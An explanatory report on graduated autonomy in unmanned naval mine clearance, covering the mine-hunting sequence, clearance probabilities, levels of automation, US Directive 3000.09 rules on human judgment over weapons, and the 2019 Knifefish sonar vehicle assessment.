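# Graduated autonomy in unmanned naval mine clearance: human approval, abort authority and the evidence for extending autonomy

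## How sea mines are cleared and which decisions can be automated

A sea mine is an explosive charge that sits in the water until a ship comes close enough to set it off. Mine countermeasures are the methods used to find, avoid, sweep and destroy mines. For decades, navies sent crewed ships into mined water to do this work. The ships were small, with quiet machinery and weak magnetic fields, so that they would not set off the mines they were looking for. Navies are now replacing them with unmanned boats and underwater vehicles, which keeps sailors out of the minefield and gives software some of the decisions they used to make there. Graduated autonomy means handing over those decisions one at a time. For example, a machine may search a channel unsupervised while a person still has to approve the explosion. How much a navy can sensibly hand over depends on what the decisions are, which depends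 on the mines.

### Types of mine

*Mine Warfare* (U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps, 1996) classifies mines by where they come to rest and what fires them. A bottom mine lies on the seabed under its own weight. Because its case does not have to float, it can hold a much larger charge than a buoyant mine, but the charge must still be close enough to the hull to damage it. Against surface ships, bottom mines work best in water shallower than about 200 feet (60 metres). A bottom mine may sink into soft ground on arrival, or waves and currents may cover it with sand later. Buried mines are much harder to find with sonar.

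A moored mine floats at a set depth on a cable attached to an anchor. Its charge is smaller, but it can threaten submarines and ships in deep water. Its weak point is the cable, which an opponent can cut. A drifting mine has no anchor and moves with the wind and current. Because it endangers neutral ships as readily as hostile ones, designers usually fit a device that sinks it after a fairly short time. Drifting mines also make maps of searched areas unreliable, because they can drift into a lane after it has been searched.

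A mine's firing mechanism matters as much as its location. A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it. In one common design, the impact breaks a vial inside a protruding horn, and the liquid from the vial completes a battery that powers the firing circuit. An influence mine can fire without contact because it has sensors for one or more of the disturbances a ship makes, such as its magnetic field, its noise, or the drop in water pressure under its moving hull. Some designs fire only when they detect several of these signals within a set time.

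Influence mines can also carry features meant to defeat clearance. A ship counter makes the mine ignore a preset number of valid signals before it is ready to fire at the next one. A delayed-arming clock keeps the mine inert for a period ranging from a few minutes to a year. Several ships crossing a minefield unharmed is therefore only weak evidence that the next ship will be safe.

### Sweeping an area and hunting single mines

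Minesweeping deals with every mine in a path at once. In mechanical sweeping, a ship or helicopter tows wires that cut the mines' mooring cables. The mines then float to the surface, usually still live, and someone has to dispose of them there. In influence sweeping, the ship or helicopter tows equipment that imitates a ship's magnetic field or noise to make the mines explode at a safe distance. The ship counter and the arming clock are there largely to hinder this method, and they force the sweeper to cover the same water repeatedly. Pressure sensors are even harder to sweep, and in 1996 US forces had no sweep that could trigger one.

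Minehunting finds mines one by one, whatever their firing mechanism. Sonar can detect a mine whose clock has not yet armed it as easily as one that is ready to fire. Burial, the material of the case and the amount of clutter (rocks, debris and other harmless objects that resemble mines on a sensor) do affect detection. A crewed minehunter can detect a mine before coming within range of the mine's sensors, whereas a sweeping ship has to pass over or near the mine before its towed gear takes effect. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps therefore prefer to hunt where the seabed allows it and to sweep elsewhere.

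Renauld Hock, writing as the Belgian Navy's project leader in *The Belgian – Dutch replacement MCM programme* (2022), says that hunting and sweeping are complementary and that a navy should in principle use both before it declares an area free of mines with limited remaining risk. He also lists buried and drifting mines among the threats for which existing forces have only limited answers. With either method, planners can reduce the area to be cleared by confining ships to a lane. If a port lies ten miles from deep water and the navigable sea is ten miles wide, clearing all of it means covering 100 square miles, while a lane half a mile wide requires only five.

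An automated sweeping boat has to hold its track and run its gear, but nobody needs to decide whether a particular object is a mine. Hunting consists almost entirely of such decisions, so the argument about human approval is mostly about hunting.

### The hunting sequence

A single crewed ship could once carry out the whole sequence, destroying each mine before searching for the next. Modern forces usually split the work. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting* (Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors, 2021) describes a search by underwater vehicles, followed by a return to the suspicious objects with other vehicles or divers. The split creates pauses in which a person can look at the evidence, but it depends on accurate positions, because the second vehicle or diver has to find what the first vehicle detected.

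Detection is the decision that a sensor return may be an object of interest. The vehicle runs back and forth over the seabed in parallel tracks, which *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (Denniston, Krogstad and colleagues, 2018) calls the common method for such surveys. Side-looking sonar images the seabed on either side. Military Times reports that the US Navy also has a helicopter-carried laser system for detecting floating mines and moored mines near the surface. Flagging a harmless return adds a little analysis. Missing a mine is worse, because it doesn't enter the list of contacts and no later stage will look for it. For a while, the error can still be corrected if an analyst reviews the recorded data after the vehicle returns or a second vehicle repeats the search.

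Classification is the decision whether a detected object is mine-like. Traditionally an operator made it with a second, sharper sonar, sometimes moving the ship to see the object from another side. With high-resolution sonar, one image can serve for both detection and classification, and automatic target recognition (software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data) can do both in one pass. US doctrine deliberately favours the "mine-like" label, which an operator keeps on any object that cannot confidently be ruled out. If the label is wrong, a vehicle or diver is sent to inspect a rock. Wrongly labelling a mine "not mine-like" has the same effect as failing to detect it, and the remedy is the same, but someone has to decide to look again. Peacetime surveys help with both errors, since a contact that matches an old one in position and appearance was probably there before anyone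 laid mines.

Identification determines whether a mine-like object is a mine, and of what type. A diver or a remotely operated vehicle returns to the object, usually with a camera, because sonar alone seldom gives a positive identification. If a harmless object is misidentified as a mine, the force wastes a charge and its commander may believe in a minefield that does not exist. If a mine is misidentified as harmless, the force drops it from the list and has little reason to return, because the object appears to have had the most careful inspection it will ever get. Either identification can be corrected until someone acts on it.

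Neutralisation makes the mine harmless. Usually a diver or vehicle places a small charge beside it, or a neutraliser, a small underwater vehicle that carries its own charge, goes to the mine and explodes there. A camera and sonar guide the approach, and the decision is whether to fire at this object at this moment. Firing at a boulder wastes one charge, but firing at a seabed cable, or while a diver is still nearby, does harm that a later inspection cannot undo. Operators can also wrongly conclude that a mine is dead. The size of the explosion is not reliable evidence, because a charge can disable a mine without setting it off, and an observer can mistake the charge's own blast for the mine's. A diver or vehicle therefore goes back to check, either at once or after the urgent work is over.

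Hammond and colleagues quantified how each step changes the probability that a mine is present. They divided a simulated minefield into cells two metres square and gave each cell a 0.003 per cent chance of holding a mine. Under their assumed sensor performance, a mine-like contact raised that chance to about 21 per cent, and identification as a mine raised it to 93 per cent. If observers then watched for a large explosion, seeing one raised the figure to 99.9 per cent, while seeing none lowered it to about 60 per cent. These values are inputs to a simulation and do not describe any particular navy's equipment. The decision to fire comes at the 93 per cent point, before the strongest evidence is available. A person who approves the charge at that point adds protection only if they notice something the identification missed.

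### Missed mines and false alarms

A false alarm is corrected when a vehicle inspects the listed contact and its camera shows a rock. These inspections take time, and on a cluttered seabed false alarms can outnumber mines many times over. A missed mine never goes on the contact list, so no vehicle is sent to inspect it, and the error may go unnoticed until the mine damages a ship whose captain believed the water was safe.

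Setting a detector to be more sensitive finds more mines but also mistakes more rocks for mines. A difficult seabed increases both missed mines and false alarms. In an illustrative mine-hunting example, *Environmental Information Improves Robotic Search Performance* (2016) assigns the best of three seabeds a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a searched cell. For the worst seabed, the figures are 65 and 40 per cent. Search results from a poor seabed, with few detections or many, are therefore weak evidence of whether mines are present.

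The timing of the harm matters more for automation than its size. A wrong detection, classification or identification changes a record, which people can correct until the next irreversible event. For a missed mine, that event is the passage of a ship. Neutralisation leaves no time for correction because the decision to fire is itself the irreversible act. This is the strongest reason for letting software sort sonar images while a person keeps control of the firing. The reason is weaker if nobody uses the available time to check the software's results. If a commander opens a channel based on a software search that no one has reviewed, the software has in effect made the final decision about every mine it missed.

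### Clearance as a product

Destroying a mine requires success at every stage, so a simple estimate of the chance of clearing any given mine multiplies the stages together:

clearance probability = coverage × detection × classification × identification × neutralisation

Coverage is the share of the mined area that the sensor searched. The other factors are success rates for mines in that area. In a hypothetical operation with 100 mines, every stage performs at 90 per cent or better.

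| Stage | Success rate | Mines still on course for clearance | Mines lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.95 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Detection | 0.90 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| Classification | 0.90 | 77.0 | 8.6 |
| Identification | 0.95 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Neutralisation | 0.95 | 69.4 | 3.7 |

The product is about 0.69, so roughly three mines in ten remain. A neutraliser that never failed would raise the figure only to 0.73, while raising detection alone from 0.90 to 0.99 would bring it to 0.76. The simulation by Hammond and colleagues uses more favourable success rates: an average of 90 per cent for detection and classification together, 95 per cent for finding a contact again for identification, and 99 per cent each for identification, finding the mine again for disposal, and neutralisation. With complete coverage and every contact followed up, these multiply to about 0.83. Here too, most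 of the loss occurs in the sonar search.

The product of the stage rates is exact if each rate describes the mines passed on by the earlier stages, in the same water. If the rates come from separate trials, multiplying them assumes that a mine's chance at one stage is independent of how it fared at the others. That assumption fails for real mines, because the mud that hides a mine from detection also blurs its shape for classification. This can make the product too pessimistic. If the first stage misses the hard mines, the ones that remain are easier than average at the next stage.

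Estimates of the remaining risk can be dangerously low when a search is repeated. *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2020) computes the remaining risk at a point on the seabed by multiplying the chances of a miss on each look. In the invented operation, a second complete and independent attempt would cut the remaining share from 31 to about 9 per cent. But if half the mines lie on ground where each look finds 95 per cent of them and half on ground where it finds 65 per cent, the average of 80 per cent suggests that two looks miss 4 per cent. They actually miss a little over 6 per cent, nearly all on the harder ground. If three mines in ten are buried too deep for the sonar, even ten passes will not find them.

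The usual NATO measure, percentage clearance, is an average over the whole minefield, and Hammond and colleagues argue that it can hide much local variation. They propose mapping the probability that a mine remains in each small cell, using sonar performance measured from the vehicle's own data. *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems* takes a similar approach, and allows for contacts that a force deliberately leaves alone because they lie outside the route it needs.

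A ship may still be at risk after a route has been cleared. CIMSEC's *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity* (2020) defines risk as the probability that a vessel on a given route suffers mine damage bad enough to end its mission. This probability depends on how many mines remain near the route and whether they would fire at that ship. If each of ten mines has an independent 0.69 probability of being cleared, the chance of clearing all ten is below 3 per cent. The commander who opens the lane therefore accepts some risk on behalf of the ships that use it, and needs to know how much of the risk estimate depends on untested rates.

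### Levels of automation and three modes

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers comes from work on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of such vehicles for search, object recovery and manipulation. It used "teleoperator" to mean a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person operates from a distance. The US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center recorded that the Office of Naval Research was sponsoring Sheridan's research on supervisory control, in which a computer handles stretches of the work while a person oversees it and steps in at intervals.

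The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision and the computer at most carries it out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer carries out its selection if the person approves. At level 6 it informs the person in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person learns afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

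Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is asleep or the link is down, a level 5 system takes no action, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead.

Three modes cover the part of the scale most relevant to mine clearance. In semi-autonomous mode, the machine needs a person's approval before selected actions, as at level 5. In supervised autonomous mode, it acts by itself unless a person stops it, as at level 6. In autonomous mode, it completes a function with no further human action, as at level 7 and above. US rules attach legal consequences to such distinctions for weapons that select and engage targets.

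Supervised autonomy puts a particular strain on the supervisor. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes automated workplaces in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A veto is useful only if the supervisor is paying attention, and watching a machine make correct decisions for hours leaves the supervisor poorly prepared to catch a wrong one.

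The modes describe the person's role, not how sophisticated the machine is. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2018) distinguishes automatic systems, which execute pre-programmed commands, from autonomous ones, which choose between courses of action. By that definition, a vehicle that follows fixed survey lines is only automatic. Under the modes, its navigation is still autonomous because it finishes the survey without human help. A far more sophisticated vehicle that plans its own approach to a mine may be semi-autonomous at the moment of firing.

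One vehicle can therefore be in several modes at once. A hypothetical neutraliser might steer to a contact on its own (autonomous navigation), slow and turn for a better camera view unless the operator objects (supervised autonomous inspection), and hold its charge until the operator approves (semi-autonomous attack). Real equipment also mixes modes. Military Times describes an unmanned US mine-clearing vehicle that follows a set route while a remote operator watches its camera and radar and can steer it away from obstacles. Calling such a vehicle "autonomous" without naming the function omits information a commander needs.

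Each mode also requires a means of communication. According to MahmoudZadeh and colleagues, many underwater vehicles can exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission, because so little data can be sent through water. A survey vehicle can work within that limit because its contacts can be reviewed on the surface later. A submerged neutraliser that needs approval to fire cannot do so if it loses the link. If it needs only the absence of a veto, losing the link makes it autonomous, even if its designers classified it differently.

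## US rules on weapons that select and engage targets

US weapons policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, draws a line close to the one between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a machine stops waiting for approval and a person keeps only a veto. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest published text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). That text mentions mines only among the things it does not cover, so applying it to a vehicle that blows up mines takes some interpretation.

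An update to the 2023 directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered one within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. By early December no public report of a new version had appeared. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, because the Secretary of Defense must tell the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Until a new version is published, programme managers can consult only the 2023 text.

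### Definitions and the standard of human judgment

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The supervised autonomous mode therefore counts as autonomous under US policy, even though the operator has a veto.

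Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon's software may identify potential targets and point them out to the operator. Once the operator has selected one, the software may track it, guide the weapon to it and determine when to fire. A neutraliser could therefore explode beside a contact an hour after an operator selected it, without further approval, and still be semi-autonomous. A navy that requires a person to approve the firing itself is applying a stricter rule than the directive's.

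Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text of the directive does not require a person to authorise every attack, although officials have repeatedly described the rule that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who did so in 2021, and says he was wrong. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator had "always been in the loop". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that says the meaning of "appropriate" can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. People can exercise the judgment beforehand, when they decide where, when and how to use the weapon. A commander who keeps divers out of a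 lane, checks the chart for cables and then releases neutralisers for two hours has exercised judgment in this sense. The officials who review the weapon decide whether it is enough.

Two developments in 2026 pull the standard in different directions. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel backed rules that would spell out what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its attack, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. A weapon can easily keep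 records under water, but supervising it there is much harder without a reliable link.

### Whether a neutraliser is a weapon system

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover most of the hunting sequence. For example, it excludes a vehicle that carries only sonar, even if that vehicle detects and classifies objects without human involvement. This exemption becomes a problem if the vehicle passes its contact list straight to an armed one, because the unarmed vehicle has then in effect chosen the targets. CSIS argues that the whole chain from sensor to weapon should be treated as a weapon system, and says that this would require changing the definition.

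The directive's exclusion of "mines" seems to cover naval and land mines themselves, not the weapons used against them, such as neutralisers. The same list excludes unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, which are weapons a force uses rather than targets it attacks. The exclusion for manually guided munitions matters more in practice. If an operator steers a neutraliser to its target through a cable, the directive probably does not apply, but this exclusion is no longer available once the vehicle finds its own way to the mine.

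The directive does not settle whether a neutraliser is a weapon, but the better reading is that an armed neutraliser that guides itself is a weapon system. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined a "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and means of delivery needed to use them. That definition does not specify what counts as a weapon. In a conflict, however, a neutraliser uses explosive force to destroy an enemy's military equipment. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, and several of its provisions concern "materiel" (equipment) targets. Its definition of an unintended engagement also covers force against "persons or objects" that nobody meant to attack. One could argue instead that a neutraliser is a disposal tool, a mobile version of the charge a diver places by hand, and that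 the directive also excludes unexploded ordnance. This argument is most persuasive for old mines in peacetime.

No public ruling confirms this. A Pentagon working group can advise a military service on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but the department does not discuss individual cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 congressional report as saying that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials still declined to name any after the directive was revised.

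### Approving a set of targets in advance

Under the directive, an operator may approve several targets at once if they form a "specific target group". The group must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Some hypothetical orders to a neutraliser illustrate the distinction.

| Operator's order | Likely category | Reason |
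|---|---|---|
| Destroy contact 14 | Semi-autonomous | The operator selected an individual target |
| Destroy contacts 14, 17 and 22, in any order, within six hours | Semi-autonomous | The group is discrete, and the machine may choose the timing |
| Destroy every contact on the software's list, which the operator has not examined | Doubtful | The group is discrete, but the software did the selecting |
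| Destroy any mine of a certain type found in this lane | Autonomous | A type of target is not a specific group |
| The same, unless the operator objects | Autonomous, operator-supervised | The operator can stop an attack but selects nothing |

Bulk approval is a doubtful case, and a navy short of time would be especially tempted to use it. An operator who approves 200 contacts with one keystroke complies with the directive's wording but adds nothing to the software's decision. The directive sets no minimum time per target and does not require the operator to look at an image of each one. It does require training and an interface that lets operators make informed decisions, which gives a reviewer some grounds to object to bulk approval.

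Even a carefully chosen list does not guarantee that the vehicle attacks what the operator chose, because it has to find each contact again. The directive deals with the same difficulty in homing missiles. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the force's procedures make it as likely as possible that only selected targets are in the area its seeker searches. For a neutraliser, that area depends on how accurately the force knows the contact's position. If similar-looking objects lie scattered at random, the chance of at least one other object within the search radius is:

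chance of a wrong candidate = 1 − e^(−density × π × radius²)

With 50 such objects per square kilometre and a search radius of 20 metres, the chance is about 6 per cent. At 500 per square kilometre it is 47 per cent, though halving the radius reduces that to about 15 per cent. Real clutter tends to gather in patches, so the risk around a typical contact would be higher than the formula gives. The same procedure could therefore keep attacks to the selected targets on a clean, sandy seabed but not on a rocky one. Drifting mines are a greater problem because the approved position is out of date almost at once.

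The definition also depends on intent. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A neutraliser could be one of these if its software can fire unaided but its crew has orders to approve each shot. Under the directive, commanders may not use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval. If the navy intends the neutraliser to have an autonomous mode, even for rare use, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover it.

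### The senior review and targets that are objects

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for research (at the first review) or acquisition (at the second). Before development, the directive requires them to verify that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The weapon must also keep its attacks within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and break off or request operator input if it cannot. Before fielding, the officials look for test results rather than plans, and for a way to monitor the weapon in use. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

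Three exemptions from this review cover weapons aimed at objects, but a weapon does not qualify just because its target is an object. The first covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks by materiel, such as incoming missiles. The second covers operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The third covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, used against materiel.

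Mine clearance fits none of these exemptions well. A mine that has lain on the seabed for a week is not making a time-critical attack, although a drifting mine heading for an anchored ship might be. The second exemption could perhaps cover an unmanned boat destroying a mine that threatened the boat itself, but not one clearing a route for other ships. The third does not cover explosive charges, because they are kinetic. A neutraliser that chose its own mines and fired without approval would therefore need the full review, even if its operator had a veto.

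The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", and a mined shipping lane in wartime would be an obvious candidate for a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Approval for one kind of mine or seabed does not automatically extend to others. The directive requires a new review if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. Whether a change requires a new review therefore depends largely on how they worded the first approval. The navy would need a second review to attack bottom mines in mud if the first approval covered "moored mines in clear water", but might not if it covered "naval mines".

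### Testing duties and the missed mine

The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a neutraliser that needs no senior review still has to meet them. The directive requires testers to examine the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. In mine warfare, that would include an enemy who lays decoys or alters a mine's shape. After the first operational tests, developers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. The directive assigns a senior official to oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, but does not specify the thresholds.

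Evidence about compliance with related guidance is not encouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four reported requirements that did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. But the directive also relies on monitoring to catch a weapon that has moved beyond the conditions of its tests.

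A larger gap for mine clearance is that the directive's limits on failure are aimed at unintended engagements, meaning force used against the wrong person or object. The directive seeks to make these acceptably rare while the weapon still does its job. Blowing up a seabed cable counts as an unintended engagement, but overlooking a mine does not, though it may sink a ship. Testing considers missed mines only when assessing whether the system is effective, and if an unarmed vehicle did the searching, the directive does not cover them at all. The Pentagon's most demanding approval process therefore applies to the decision to fire, while a decision to let software declare a channel clear goes through ordinary acquisition and testing.

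### The 2021 safety guide

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers unmanned systems in general, addresses part of that gap. It sets out nine precepts for managing a programme, twelve for operating a system and fifteen for designing one, including some on lost links and recovery. The guide is advisory and does not alter the directive. A programme may depart from a precept, but it should record the engineering reason and get approval from whoever is responsible for accepting the risk.

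The guide distinguishes a "command entity", which is always a person, from a "control entity", which may be a person or software. A commander can hand control of a vehicle to software and take it back. A chart in the guide relates the machine's decision-making to the autonomy it may have. Because one vehicle can be in several modes at once, it makes sense to apply such a chart to each function separately.

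The guide's most useful device for this purpose is the deterministic checkpoint, a fixed and verifiable point at which a person or simple software can approve or intervene. Software is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same result. Simple software is suitable because engineers can work through all its conditions in advance, which they cannot do for every image a trained recognition program might receive. A neutraliser might have such a checkpoint just before it arms its charge. The software would let the vehicle proceed only if it was within 15 metres of an approved contact, it was inside the area cleared for firing, and the approval had not expired. The recognition program could not override these conditions, however high its confidence score.

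This kind of checkpoint protects against the correct charge detonating in the wrong place. It does not check whether the approved contact is a mine, so a boulder at the approved coordinates would pass. A software checkpoint also does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous, because the directive still requires an operator to have selected the target. Having a person at the checkpoint can satisfy both documents. The Barracuda, a US neutraliser that waits for approval, is meant to work this way.

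The guide also requires newly learned behaviour to be validated before use. A vehicle may collect images of an unfamiliar seabed during a mission, but it should not retrain itself on them and immediately act on the result. The directive, however, requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. Validation is likely to be the slow part, because testers need objects whose identity they already know to measure whether a retrained program is better, and they may have very few on a new seabed. They can lay surrogate mines, which are harmless objects that resemble real mines to the sensors, or send vehicles to inspect a sample of contacts. Both take time in an area the navy wants to clear quickly.

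### Allied policy and the UN talks

British policy is similar in substance to American policy. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable. That phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include governability, which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US directive contains nearly the same principle. Neither policy sets a separate standard for weapons that attack only objects.

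Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the group had considered political declarations and regulation. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations had called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States did not support. The forum works by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block an agreement. Outside the forum, 58 states had endorsed a non-binding US declaration on military AI by November 2024.

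### Whether mine clearance is a low-risk use of autonomy

The campaign for a ban rests largely on concerns about accountability and two rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. Both rules are easier to follow when the target is a mine on the seabed. It has nobody inside, it cannot surrender, and destroying it protects civilian ships as well as warships. Most mines also stay where they are, which gives a force time to inspect them and keep people away before it fires. If the alternative is to send a diver, requiring a human to work close to the mine puts that person in danger. On these grounds, a neutraliser is a much better candidate for autonomy than a drone that targets soldiers.

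The objection is that the vehicle may mistake a pipeline, a wreck or a cable that carries a country's communications for a mine. Even when the target is a mine, a diver or a fishing boat may be close to it when it explodes. An enemy who knows how the software works can exploit it, for instance by laying decoys beside a cable so that the clearance force damages the cable. Autonomy may also spread to other targets. Software that finds a metal object under water and steers a charge to it could, with changes, attack a crewed submarine. The directive would require a new review for such a large change of targets, but the engineering would already exist.

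Controlling the location and the list of targets can answer much of this objection. If a person has selected each contact from a camera image, in a lane that is free of cables and closed to divers, letting the machine choose when to fire adds little risk to people. This argument depends on the person's check of each contact, which is lost if the machine also selects the contacts.

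## The Knifefish sea test: what success against familiar mines can show

Directive 3000.09 does not cover an unarmed vehicle that only searches, so a navy depends on ordinary testing to learn whether the vehicle's software misses mines. Knifefish, a search vehicle that General Dynamics Mission Systems developed for the US Navy, had such a test in May 2019. Its developers had already worked with the same kinds of mine on similar seabeds, so even a perfect score would have been good evidence only of how well Knifefish finds those mines in that kind of water.

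### The vehicle and the May 2019 assessment

Knifefish is an untethered, torpedo-shaped underwater vehicle about 6.7 metres long. Its host ship stays outside the minefield. NAVSEA's *US Navy's Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019), an announcement from the command that buys the Navy's ships and equipment, describes the vehicle's low-frequency sonar for finding moored, bottom and buried mines in heavily cluttered water. Low-frequency sound penetrates sediment better than the higher frequencies that produce sharp images.

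The vehicle surveys an area that its operator has chosen, and its satellite modem works only when it surfaces. After the crew recovers it, a post-mission analysis station on the host ship processes the recorded data with machine learning software, which learns from examples how to recognise a mine. The survey is autonomous, but operators can review the results on board before anyone acts on them.

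*Knifefish UUV* describes the assessment, which the Navy ran near the entrance to Boston harbour. The report comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that reports on weapons independently of the services. Trained Navy operators completed twelve missions, six in each of two areas. The areas contained surrogate moored and bottom mines, some of them buried, which the Navy's operational test force had accredited to represent foreign mines. On the sixth and twelfth missions, the crew launched an additional vehicle in neighbouring water without targets to check that vehicles working at the same time would not interfere with each other.

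The Navy wanted Knifefish to identify mines as well as detect and classify them, an ambitious goal for a system without a camera. DOT&E concluded that the system needed further development before it would be effective and suitable for its intended use. The full results are in a classified report from January 2020, and the public version does not give the number of surrogate mines laid or found.

### What the assessment left unknown

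DOT&E considered the testing adequate for its objectives, but those objectives were narrow. The developers had trained and tuned the classification algorithm in areas similar to the two test areas, so DOT&E could not assess how well Knifefish would perform in new ones. Recognition software can learn the background along with the object. If every surrogate mine in the training images lies on flat sand, for example, the software may treat features of the sand as signs of a mine, and then score well over sand but worse over mud or rock. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification* (2025) treats this dependence on the background as a fault to be trained out of sonar classifiers.

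The programme had used the Boston area before. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy and General Dynamics test Knifefish mine hunting undersea drone* reports an earlier evaluation there with Navy-supplied targets, and the Navy's programme manager said afterwards that the system had performed well. General Dynamics (2018) announced that Knifefish had passed acceptance tests off Boston, again with Navy test targets. These claims come from the buyer and the manufacturer, and neither included a detection rate. DOT&E does not name the areas where the developers tuned the algorithm, but these earlier tests make the overlap unsurprising.

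The surrogates represented a limited number of mine variants, which the developers had also used. The test therefore provided no data on other variants. Software trained on one cylindrical mine might well recognise a slightly longer one, but this assessment did not test that.

DOT&E also had no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from clutter, which is a serious gap because the vehicle is meant for cluttered water. Software that labelled every object mine-like would find every mine in a trial that scored only mines. A detection rate is therefore useful only when reported with the false alarm rate at the same sensitivity setting.

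Test limitations kept DOT&E from fully assessing how performance changed with burial depth. Depth matters because a single success rate for "buried mines" could come mostly from mines under a few centimetres of sand.

Knifefish exceeded the Navy's threshold for operational availability, roughly the share of time a system is ready for use, but missed the threshold for reliability. Hardware failures in the vehicle ended two sorties early, and hardware and software faults delayed the analysis afterwards. Ending a sortie early leaves some of the seabed unsearched, which lowers the coverage term in the clearance calculation no matter how good the classifier is. DOT&E did not evaluate cybersecurity because the system was still in development.

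### From initial production to removal from the ship package

The Navy approved initial production in August 2019, three months after the assessment and five months before DOT&E finished its classified report. NAVSEA planned for 30 systems. Twenty-four were for the mine countermeasures package of the littoral combat ship, a small warship with interchangeable equipment, and six were for other vessels. Seapower (2019) reported that the first production contract was worth $44.6 million. By the time the company delivered the first production system, the work since September 2019 was worth $62.1 million, according to Janes' *GDMS delivers first LRIP Knifefish SMCM UUV system to USN*.

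Buying a few early systems can be sensible, since testers need vehicles to test. DOT&E had asked for upgrades and for more trials in environments where nobody had yet assessed Knifefish. Slides from NAVSEA (2022) show that the Navy's plans moved in that direction, with a Block I upgrade for all five early systems, an operational test in fiscal 2023, and work to improve performance in deeper water and on complex seabeds.

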